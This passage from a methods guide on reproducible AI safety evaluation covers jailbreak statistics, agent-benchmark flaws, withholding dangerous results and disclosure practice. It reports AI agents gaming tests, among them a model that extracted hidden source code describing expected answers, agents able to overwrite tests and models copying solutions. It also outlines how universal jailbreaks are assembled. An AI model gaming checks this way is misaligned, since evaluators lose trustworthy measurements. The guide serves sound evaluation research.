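Here $y_{it}$ is the verdict on response $t$ to prompt $i$, and $D$ is 1 for the defended version and 0 for the other. The average level is $\mu$, the effect of the defence is $\beta$, and $u_i$ measures how easy prompt $i$ is to exploit. A large $\tau$ means that prompts differ greatly.

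Keller and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data and on 22 models across three capability benchmarks. The mixed models' estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as that $u_i$ in the equation above is normally distributed. The fitted model provides some ways to check these assumptions.

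It also provides information that an average does not. A set of models scored about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. NIST found that the models answered each table question more consistently from run to run than each fallacy question, but that the table questions differed more from one another. In a jailbreak test, separating variation between runs from variation between questions would distinguish a defence that fails reliably on a few requests from one that fails occasionally on all of them.

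Bayesian versions of these models are called hierarchical. They treat each scenario's rate as a draw from a common distribution, so an extreme estimate based on a few runs moves towards the average. In simulations of small clustered tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model with clusters achieved the right coverage at every sample size. Even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. The comparison favoured the Bayesian method, because the simulated data followed the same assumptions as the analysis. On simulated data that broke those assumptions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the textbook ones.

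*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's hierarchical Bayesian framework, to tests that end early. The study compared conclusions from full runs of 2,000 trials with conclusions from the same runs cut off where a stopping rule would have ended them. It reports the random seed, the number of simulation chains and draws, and the use of 94% intervals. A reader needs all of these, plus the prior assumptions, to regenerate a Bayesian result.

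*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the software library evalstats, commits instead to non-Bayesian methods. It concedes that one of its recommendations for intervals is evidence for the Bayesian approach. It also argues that choosing the wrong school of statistics is a much smaller risk than reporting no uncertainty or trusting a judge's raw scores.

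That seems right for most safety claims. The methods give nearly the same results for 200 unrelated prompts with 40 successes, and they differ most when there are few groups or few successes. A hierarchical model is worth the effort for 25 scenarios if the package includes the individual results so that readers can try a simpler method.

### What zero successes can show

Suppose the defended model had resisted the attack on all 200 prompts. If the true success rate were $p$, the probability of no successes would be $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a one-sided upper bound:

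$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%$$

A handy approximation is the rule of three, $3/n$. The 1.8% in the earlier table is slightly higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper limit.

The bound works well for common harms but is nearly useless for rare ones. A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000 would pass this test 82% of the time. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts are enough to bring the chance of a false pass below 5% when the true rate is 1%. A rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000 prompts, and a rate of 0.001% requires about 300,000. Kaur argues that developers should rely on other evidence for the rarest and most serious harms instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

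Clustering among trials weakens the bound further. Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size such as 45 into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Researchers should report the exact bound using the actual number of trials, then a second bound from a model of the dependence between trials.

The 1.5% figure also does not cover an attacker who adapts. The 200 failures came from one fixed attack on prompts from one collection, and attempts that build on earlier ones are not independent trials. Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages. A new trial has to start over with a different person or seed and no information from earlier trials.

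By that count, the bounds become very weak. One failed campaign gives an upper bound of 95% on the success rate of such campaigns, and five failed campaigns give 45%. Getting below 5% would take 59 failed campaigns, and the result would still apply only to attackers with similar skill and resources.

Skilled attackers can nevertheless provide strong evidence, as Kaur shows by comparing how likely an attack is to fail against a safe model and an unsafe one. Suppose a campaign breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptably safe ones 10% of the time. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely against a safe model. If the figures are 90% and 85%, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely against a safe model, and five failures together are weaker evidence than one failure in the first example.

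To estimate the 90%, the researchers need a positive control, meaning a model known to have the weakness, such as the undefended version. The estimate will be too optimistic if the target behaves better when it detects a test. Kaur adds that the rate against acceptably safe models is even harder to measure.

### Many comparisons and chosen seeds

At the usual significance threshold, a test of a useless defence has a 5% chance of finding an apparent effect. If researchers try 20 useless variants and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks effective is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. If the invented defence were the best of 20 variants, its p-value of 0.4% would no longer be significant, because the corrected threshold is 0.25%.

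Holm's method gives the same protection with more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Leaderboards need such a correction because comparing every pair of ten models takes 45 tests. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for comparing models, re-analyses one public comparison. After correction, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

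Choosing among random seeds has the same effect as choosing among variants. If the defended model's ASR varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the lowest of ten runs will be about three points below the average. Krishnamachari suggests at least ten seeds and preferably 30, and advises against claims based on one run. Researchers should pick the seeds before they start and report every result, or at least the average and spread.

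Stopping a test as soon as the p-value falls below 5% is another hidden form of selection, because each look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. *Don't Pass@k* recommends stopping when the interval reaches a width chosen beforehand, which is safer.

Changing the temperature to make results less noisy can also mislead. In one of Miller's examples, lowering it to zero raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

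### Writing the analysis plan first

Preregistration means depositing a dated plan before collecting the results. It lets readers see which comparisons the researchers intended to make and which they thought of later. Kaur recommends registering the harm categories, the smallest harm rate the test should detect, the sampling method and the decision rule. Krishnamachari adds that researchers should choose one primary measure and report the secondary ones even if they are unfavourable.

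For the invented study, the protocol already defines the success rate and the prompts. The statistical part could be short:

- The primary result is the paired difference in the any-of-ten rate, with a 95% interval clustered by prompt family.
- The researchers will claim an improvement only if the whole interval is above zero.
- Over-refusal and performance on ordinary tasks are secondary results and will appear whatever they show.
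- The researchers will test differences between harm categories with Holm's correction.
- They will collect all 8,000 responses before calculating any success rate.

The researchers may still explore the data afterwards. If they notice that the defence works especially well on fraud, they can report this as an idea for a new test. The plan makes it hard to present that finding as the original hypothesis. But it can't reveal runs made before registration, so the package still needs the list of every run.

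### From verdicts to tables

The analysis script should start from the verdict file and produce every number in the paper without manual copying. This short Python version covers the main result. The verdict file has one row per prompt, with a family label and a 1 or 0 for each version of the model.

```python
import pandas as pd
from scipy.stats import binomtest

v = pd.read_csv("verdicts.csv")
n = len(v)
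assert n == 200 and v.prompt_id.is_unique
assert v[["undefended", "defended"]].isin([0, 1]).all().all()

for arm in ["undefended", "defended"]:
    k = int(v[arm].sum())
    ci = binomtest(k, n).proportion_ci(method="wilson")
    print(arm, k, k / n, ci.low, ci.high)

d = v.undefended - v.defended
b, c = int((d == 1).sum()), int((d == -1).sum())
group_sums = (d - d.mean()).groupby(v.family).sum()
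se = (group_sums ** 2).sum() ** 0.5 / n
print("difference", d.mean(), d.mean() - 1.96 * se, d.mean() + 1.96 * se)
print("McNemar, exact p-value", binomtest(b, b + c).pvalue)
```

The checks near the top of the script stop it if a prompt is missing or duplicated or a verdict is blank, so failed runs can't shrink the denominator unnoticed.

Published code also lets readers find errors that they couldn't detect from a printed confidence interval. Miller noticed that the technical report on the Llama 3 models had used the formula for yes-or-no results on scores that could take fractional values, which made some intervals too wide. The report also appeared to ignore the grouping of questions in reading tests, which would make other intervals too narrow. A jailbreak study could make the first mistake by using the yes-or-no formula for an average StrongREJECT score, because individual StrongREJECT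 scores can also be fractional.

Besides the script, the package should include its expected output and a seed for any bootstrap or Bayesian simulation, so that a reader can tell whether the script ran correctly. A team that re-scores the saved responses with a different judge can put its verdicts into the same file and see whether the interval for the defence still excludes zero.

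## Test environments and scoring code for AI agents

So far, the invented defence has protected a model that only writes text. Suppose the researchers also test it on an agent, a model that uses software tools over many steps. This agent reads email, searches files and makes payments, and the attacker hides an instruction in one of the emails. The attack succeeds if the agent does something harmful, regardless of what it writes. The scoring code therefore usually checks the environment after the run, for example to see whether money reached the attacker's account.

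Agent runs are harder to repeat than single responses because each action changes what the agent sees next. A missing file or a slow server can alter everything that follows, so the package has to include the agent's whole working environment.

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Scaffold, at an exact commit | A reader's scaffold changes the score by more than the defence does |
| Container images | Rebuilt images contain newer libraries, and some verdicts change |
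| Tool code and permissions | Nobody can tell whether the agent was able to make the payment at all |
| Network rules | The agent looks up the answer, or a test fails because it can't download a file |
| Limits on time, tokens, steps and memory | An agent that ran out of time looks like one that resisted the attack |
| Scoring tests | Nobody can find out which actions counted as harmful |
| Reference solution | Nobody can confirm that the task is possible |
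| Every tool call, its result and the final state | Refusals, crashes and cheating all look the same |

Some benchmarks omit the scoring code. MCPTox, a set of attacks hidden in tool descriptions, comes with finished labels but no scorer. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) describes a scorer rebuilt from the published categories, but only 203 of the 1,348 cases contained the information required for scoring. On those cases, the rebuilt scorer had a recall of 95.3% and a false positive rate of 0.7% against the published labels.

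### Tests that reject correct work

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which was compiled from known failures and mainly covers task validity and outcome validity. A test has task validity if agents with the ability being tested can complete the task and other agents can't. It has outcome validity if the scoring code passes the work when the task is done and fails it otherwise. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in how they reported results.

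These ten benchmarks measure capabilities such as writing software or using websites, not safety. But safety tests for agents use the same kinds of containers and scoring code, so they can fail in the same ways.

The best-documented failures come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. An agent reads a description of a fault in a real program and changes the code to fix it, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after three engineers independently checked each problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's February 2026 audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

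They found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description did not specify. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The remaining seven had other faults.

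OpenAI audited only 138 problems that a strong model found difficult, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of all 500, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported in July 2026 that an automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher then reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all public tasks), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both counts omit any broken tasks that the filter missed. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

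*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a separate audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. This estimate differs from OpenAI's partly because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests pass incomplete work.

Models can pass broken tasks, so these tasks don't always lower a score. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 of 731 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of the successes were on broken tasks. The model may have guessed the hidden requirements, seen the solutions in training or passed tests that checked too little. To correct a published score, readers therefore need to know which tasks were judged broken, because subtracting the number of broken tasks from the denominator would still leave the successes on those tasks in the numerator.

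### Passing without doing the work

τ-bench tests customer-service agents. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that only returns empty replies passes all of these tasks. Its score of 38% beats the 35% of an agent based on GPT-4o, which was really trying to help customers.

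A scorer can also count failed attempts as successes if it checks only for signs of success. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. For one type of attack, it checked whether a certain command appeared in the database log, but not whether the database had executed it. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

Other agents pass because they can access the tests or solutions. SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the agent's machine. An agent could overwrite the tests without the password and score 100% while solving nothing. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding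 test is broken*.

### Infrastructure errors counted as failures

OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer. Thirteen of the 46 tasks in its browser section stopped working because real websites changed after its release. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one leading agent's score by 28 percentage points. They recommend freezing the environment at release, avoiding live websites, and stopping the evaluation when an outside service fails.

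Errors that invalidate a run can make an agent look safer on a safety test, as empty replies do on a jailbreak test. The scoring code therefore needs a third verdict for invalid runs, and the protocol must specify in advance how to treat them when calculating the success rate.

The number of invalid runs can be large. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran InjecAgent, a test of whether agents obey instructions hidden in tool results, on 22 models. Between 38.7% and 100% of each model's outputs were usable. For the model with the lowest share, the score would differ by 61.3 points depending on whether all unusable outputs were counted as safe or as successful attacks. A score based only on usable outputs hides this uncertainty unless the package also reports how many outputs were usable.

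### Audits of agent-safety benchmarks

InjecAgent was one of four agent-safety benchmarks in the audit by Wang and colleagues. Another was R-Judge, which asks a model to label stored records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the "unsafe" label. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of records that really are unsafe, $\pi$. In R-Judge that share is 52.7%, so the program would score

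$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi} = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1.527} \approx 0.69$$

This beats five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five can distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The same program would have a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe records) of 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

AgentHarm, also in the audit, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Wang and colleagues define its safety score as one minus that measure, so an agent that does nothing would get a perfect safety score, and an agent that tries and fails can score the same as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe.

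ASB, an agent-security benchmark, counts an attack as successful if the agent calls a harmful tool, even if the agent also refuses. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* reports that 5% to 28% of the scored successes include a refusal. Counting these cases makes sense if the call alone does the damage, as a payment would, but is harder to justify if the agent stops before any damage is done. The study reports the success rate with and without these cases, which requires records of the agent's words as well as its tool calls.

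Tools may not work as described. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared tools' descriptions with their code. In AgentDojo, at least five of the 25 tools that change something in the test environment did not fully match their descriptions. One was supposed to remove a cancelled event from the calendar, but the event still appeared when the agent looked. The re-tests of published defences took their prompt-injection scenarios from AgentDojo.

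AgentDojo's published scores may still be correct. Bellibatlu and colleagues distinguish between a fault that could affect a verdict and one that does. For 19 of the 20 travel tasks, they could not rule out that the scorer read data affected by a fault in the car-rental tool, but none of those tasks involves renting a car. The clearest effect on scoring was in MedAgentBench, a capability test with simulated patient records. Its tool reported that agents' changes were saved when nothing had been saved. The scorer counted this message as evidence, so the test measured whether agents sent the right request rather than whether any record changed.

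Saved agent runs can be graded again if an audit finds errors in the scoring code. The first scorer for *DeputyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for workplace agents, omitted harm checks on 121 of 188 test cases. Because the runs had been saved, the corrected scorer could regrade 20,022 of them without rerunning any agents.

### How one rule for cheating changed a result

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, published its measurements of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

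METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It calculated the time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

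METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure underestimates the model if it could also have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a success measures the model's ability to get a passing score by any means. Discarding it requires assuming that the remaining runs are representative, and doing so left no data for several informative long tasks. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer, according to METR's January 2026 update.

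Because the estimates differ more than twentyfold, the protocol should specify what counts as cheating, how the researchers will detect it and how it affects the score. The wording of the task also matters, because METR believes prompts and instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

For each run, the package should record separately whether the work passed the tests and whether the researchers judged it to be cheating. Suppose an agent makes 200 attempts and passes the tests honestly in 100, passes by cheating in 40 and fails in 60. The success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 62.5% if the researchers discard the cheating runs. A reader can calculate all three rates from the two labels, but only one from a single column of final verdicts. Readers can also use the full action records to challenge the cheating labels.

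Outside checks are particularly useful when the developer can influence what is published. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Re-executing old evaluations

The test environment can change a verdict even when the scoring rule is fixed and the agent's work is saved. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, measured how often this happened in the published archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites its own coding agent and tests each version on problems from SWE-bench Verified. They repeated the tests on the saved code changes without running the agents again. This is a form of re-scoring, though one that needs containers and computing power.

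The researchers selected 1,929 evaluations covering 15 versions of the agent. They ran the tests for each one three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor. They preregistered their plan and examined whether repeating the tests would change which version was judged best or how the full system ranked against two reduced variants.

Neither decision changed. Only two evaluations gave different verdicts across the three ordinary repetitions. Another 23, or 1.19%, disagreed with the archive in all six runs:

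- Seven involved a list of required tests that the benchmark's maintainers had since revised.
- Nine involved tests that needed a web page, which the isolated containers could not reach.
- Seven had no known cause, and the disagreement disappeared on a second machine.

When Ding and colleagues used rebuilt container images, 16 majority verdicts changed (0.83%), again without affecting either decision. The best version solved 100 of 200 problems and the runner-up 87, so at least 13 verdicts would have had to change in the runner-up's favor to remove that lead. The top two variants could have swapped places after only seven changes, fewer than the 23 disagreements. Their ranking held partly because none of those 23 were in the second-placed variant. Changes to around 1% of verdicts could therefore matter in a closer comparison. The 23 disagreements also came from only four problems, so an analysis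 should group them by problem.

In a separate experiment, Ding and colleagues examined graders that run without internet access and store the software libraries the reference solution needs. They selected 11 tasks where this setup might cause problems. The reference solution passed on all 11, but the grader rejected six of 15 other solutions that the benchmark had accepted. All six passed once the researchers supplied the missing libraries. This shows that a passing reference solution is not enough to validate a grader. The sample was not random, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

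The package contains the registered plans, the scripts, the verdict on every run, and identifiers and hashes for the inputs. It omits the code changes, task files and reference solutions, partly to keep benchmark answers out of training data. Readers can regenerate the figures and some of the analyses from the released records, but regenerating the main reports also requires files from other repositories or from a new run. To repeat the tests, readers must obtain the original inputs and check them against the hashes.

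Identifying the right container image is harder. The package for the Darwin Gödel Machine study gives the identifiers of images stored on the researchers' own machine. Outsiders can use these to confirm that a copy is correct, but not to download one. A registry digest would be better because it identifies an image on a public server. Rebuilding images changed 16 verdicts, so researchers should also archive the images themselves where licences allow.

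### Checks to run before release

The cheapest way to find many of these faults is to replace the model with short scripts whose correct scores are known. For the email agent in the invented example, the researchers could use four:

| Script | Hidden attack | Ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Fails | Not completed |
| Follows the reference solution | Fails | Completed |
| Completes the task correctly in another way | Fails | Completed |
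| Obeys the hidden instruction, then stops | Succeeds | Not completed |

If the scorer passes the do-nothing script on an ordinary task, it has the same fault as τ-bench. When doing nothing is the right answer, the task should also require the agent to explain why it can't help. Only the fourth script checks whether the scorer can detect harm at all. Using several scripts that cause harm in different ways is better, because *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) warns that automatic checks can miss violations that don't follow the expected pattern. On 284 held-out examples, *DeputyBench*'s corrected scorer missed 12 of 170 harmful cases and wrongly flagged five of 114 harmless ones.

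Researchers should score the same work several times, on more than one machine if possible. In a follow-up by Ding and colleagues, a reference solution failed one of three identical runs because of an intermittent crash. Their registered rules required every run of the reference solution to pass, so the follow-up was inconclusive. Ding and colleagues suggest screening out unstable tasks before the main experiment and stating that the results apply only to the tasks that remain.

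A team using someone else's benchmark can also try to reproduce a published score before testing anything new. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, describes doing this with OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4. CAIS also documented its hardware and resource limits.

People should read a random sample of complete action records, drawn separately from the successes, failures and invalid runs. A model can help to search the records, but its labels need the same checks as any other judge's. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a useful scheme for recording flaws found this way: whether the flaw made the score misleading, how actively the agent exploited it, and which part of the benchmark needs repair. The scheme counts a scoring error even if the agent did nothing to cause it.

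If the researchers read 59 randomly chosen successes and find nothing wrong, the 95% upper bound on the share of invalid successes is about 5%, provided the runs are independent. Reading only ten gives a bound of about 26%. For a more systematic search, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) lists 30 yes-or-no questions on topics such as isolation, permissions and scoring. The researchers should publish their answers with the package, along with the four scripts and the scores they received, so that anyone who later changes the environment can run the same checks.

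## Material that is dangerous or must stay secret

The full package for the invented defence would contain text that nobody should publish. If some of the 200 base prompts concern weapons, for instance, some of the 8,000 responses may contain working instructions. Researchers also withhold files because publication would spoil the test, or because the files are private or belong to someone else. The missing files determine what outsiders can still check.

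| Withheld file | Usual reason | Checks that outsiders can still make |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | They help an attacker | Re-analyse, re-run, re-implement |
| Attack code and altered prompts | They help an attacker | Re-analyse, re-score, and re-implement as far as the description allows |
| Test prompts | Publication would spoil the test | Re-analyse, and re-implement with new prompts of the same kind |
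| Model weights | They are proprietary | Re-analyse, re-score, and re-run for as long as the provider offers the same version |
| Real users' conversations | They are private | Re-analyse, and re-score an edited version |

Re-analysis remains possible in every row of the table because it needs only the list of verdicts, which is harmless, so researchers rarely have a good reason to withhold it. Re-scoring is usually impossible when the test prompts are secret, because it requires the model's responses, which often repeat the prompts.

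Researchers have to consider the files together when deciding what to withhold. Withholding the responses protects very little if the prompts, the attack code and an open model are all public, because anyone can regenerate them.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, published a ranking of four leading models by how well they resist jailbreaks. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 building blocks, such as role-play framings and text encodings, into 1,000 random attacks and 500 that an experienced red-teamer designed.

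An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if, in at least one domain, it succeeded on half of eight requests, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75% of the full set of 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
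| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The public can check only part of the result that FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes as a measure "anyone can check". The public report gives the model versions, stages, thresholds, the judge's error rates and some abridged examples, but redacts details of the successful attacks. Governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can request the full version. The four companies saw it before publication and could correct factual errors.

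The public figures are enough to show that the judge's false successes can't explain Grok 4.5's 63 universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 600 responses and found that it counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. At that rate of false successes, an attack that never worked would score about two on the final 72 requests, far short of the 54 it needs.

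The judge's misses are more of a problem. In biology it missed 33% of real successes, so even an attack that always worked would be expected to score about 48 and fail. In cyber it missed 11.4%, so the same attack would be expected to score about 64 and pass. The expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. The same judge graded both versions, so the drop probably reflects a real improvement, but finding none is weak evidence that Grok 4.5 is secure in biology. The 33% is imprecise because it rests on only about 60 human-labelled successes, and the judge may miss fewer when an attack produces very clear answers.

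Nobody without the full version of the toolkit can repeat the tests as FAR.AI ran them. Outsiders could build a similar toolkit from public sources, but if it ranked the models differently, they couldn't tell whether the difference came from the attacks or from changes to the models.

### Whether to publish attacks

The best argument for publishing attacks is that open testing reveals weak defences. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested had looked strong in their original papers. In 2024, Chao and colleagues published their jailbreaks, although they noted that researchers were reluctant to do so because of possible misuse. Their JailbreakBench repository stores the prompts, responses, verdicts, settings and number of queries for each attack. HarmBench, released the same year, also published its harmful behaviours and standard attack code.

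Secrecy may also do little to stop attackers. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the building blocks of some successful attacks came from public forums and code repositories that a person could find in about fifteen minutes. An attack's exact wording may also stop working once it is widely shared. Timm and colleagues rewrote public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected providers to have blocked the widely shared versions.

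But they also say that the underlying mechanism still works with new wording, which is a reason to be careful with a new mechanism. Exact wordings can also keep working. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a jailbreak shared on social media for the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Developers can't fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so a published attack can keep working on those copies indefinitely.

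Universal attacks strengthen the case for secrecy because someone with no skill can reuse one attack on many requests. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. An accurate answer about a weapon also stays useful after the attack that produced it stops working. Souly and colleagues found that some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.

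There is little evidence on how long attack strings keep working. Timm and colleagues assumed that providers had blocked public prompts but did not measure this, and the DeepSeek case is a single example. The two sides are partly arguing about different files. Publishing an old attack string does little harm if it targets a hosted model that has since been retired, and public readers gain little from detailed weapons instructions that a few approved experts could grade. A new universal attack is the difficult case because it is the most useful to other researchers and also the most dangerous.

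### Redacted responses and harmless stand-ins

To redact a response, researchers first grade the full text and save the verdict. They replace the dangerous details with marked gaps and publish the edited text with the original verdict. Timm and colleagues similarly replace the organisms' names with placeholders in a sample request about a drug-resistant bacterium.

Redaction removes details that many judges use to score responses. StrongREJECT, for example, rates how specific a response is, so it would probably give the redacted text a lower score. Readers can't check whether the withheld quantities and steps would have been useful, but they can still check whether the model refused, changed the subject or produced nonsense. That second check would have revealed that some responses counted as successes for translation attacks had no useful content.

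Testing the attack on a harmless topic would let the researchers publish every response. For example, they could train a copy of the model to refuse questions about baking, then attack it. This would show whether the attack code runs and how the judge grades a detailed answer. It wouldn't show whether the attack gets past a filter for weapons content, because a cake recipe wouldn't trigger that filter. Harmless stand-ins are therefore useful for testing the package, but they are a poor substitute for reproducing the main result.

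Questions are usually safer to publish than attacks or answers. FAR.AI published online *ClearHarm*, its set of questions about building weapons, but restricts access to the attacks used for its leaderboard.

Researchers who restrict files to approved readers should state who qualifies, who decides and how long a decision takes. Approved readers should also be free to publish conclusions that disagree with the original result, because they may be the only people able to find a mistake.

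### Telling the developer first

In coordinated disclosure, a standard procedure in software security, a researcher reports a flaw privately and the company gets a fixed time to repair it. This is typically 30, 60 or 90 days (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, *AILuminate Security*, 2025). The researcher then publishes even if the company has done nothing, which gives the company a reason to act.

Delaying publication of an attack on a hosted model makes replication harder, because the developer may block the attack before outsiders can re-run it. Researchers who delay should therefore ask an independent group to re-run the attack during the waiting period.

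Reporting programmes can also prevent publication altogether. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants in Anthropic's programme need the company's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, responses and findings. Researchers who use these programmes may be unable to release any package, and it is unclear whether they may tell another company that the same attack works on its model.

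Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, share it with other affected companies, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

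Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so the article draws on direct experience but isn't a neutral survey. It proposes agreements that keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a deadline. It also proposes an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers from several universities released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

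Anyone who re-runs a jailbreak on a hosted model has to send it harmful requests, which can get their account suspended. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) points out that a legal promise of protection doesn't stop a company from suspending a researcher's account. It calls for technical protection as well, such as advance review of good-faith research or at least a review of unfair suspensions. Until such protection is common, researchers should report whether their experiments needed special permission from the provider, because a reader with an ordinary account may lose it halfway through a re-run.

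### A public sample beside a secret set

AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, has a practice set for development and a hidden official set for scoring. Readers can inspect the practice prompts and try their software on them, and developers can't train on the official ones. If both sets are random samples from one pool, a model that does much better on the practice set may have learned those prompts.

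Version 0.5 of the related jailbreak benchmark used prompts from the practice set but kept its attacks secret. Goel and colleagues described the attacks privately to the owners of the tested systems. They will not name the papers the attacks came from, because this could compromise the benchmark. This is more secretive than coordinated disclosure, which normally ends in publication.

Secrecy is a serious drawback here because the results depend heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes. Goel and colleagues found that all but one of the text attacks lowered at least one system's safety score by more than 30 points. The two strongest had a large effect overall, and the weakest had almost none. All attacks count equally, so adding weak ones would make every system look more resistant. Outsiders know the attacks only by number and can't judge whether the mix resembles real misuse.

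MLCommons did publish the judge's error rates for that version, which were 17.1% for responses wrongly marked safe and 29.7% for those wrongly marked unsafe. Publishing error rates doesn't help anyone cheat, and it shows readers that small score gaps between systems may mean nothing.

### Fixing hidden data in advance

When a benchmark is secret, readers also need some assurance that its owners didn't change the prompts after seeing the results. A short code called a cryptographic commitment can provide this. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that the code reveals nothing about the hidden message (here, the prompts) and can't later be matched to a different one.

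Suppose the researchers behind the invented defence keep their 200 base prompts secret. Before the test, they run this code on each one:

```python
import hashlib, secrets

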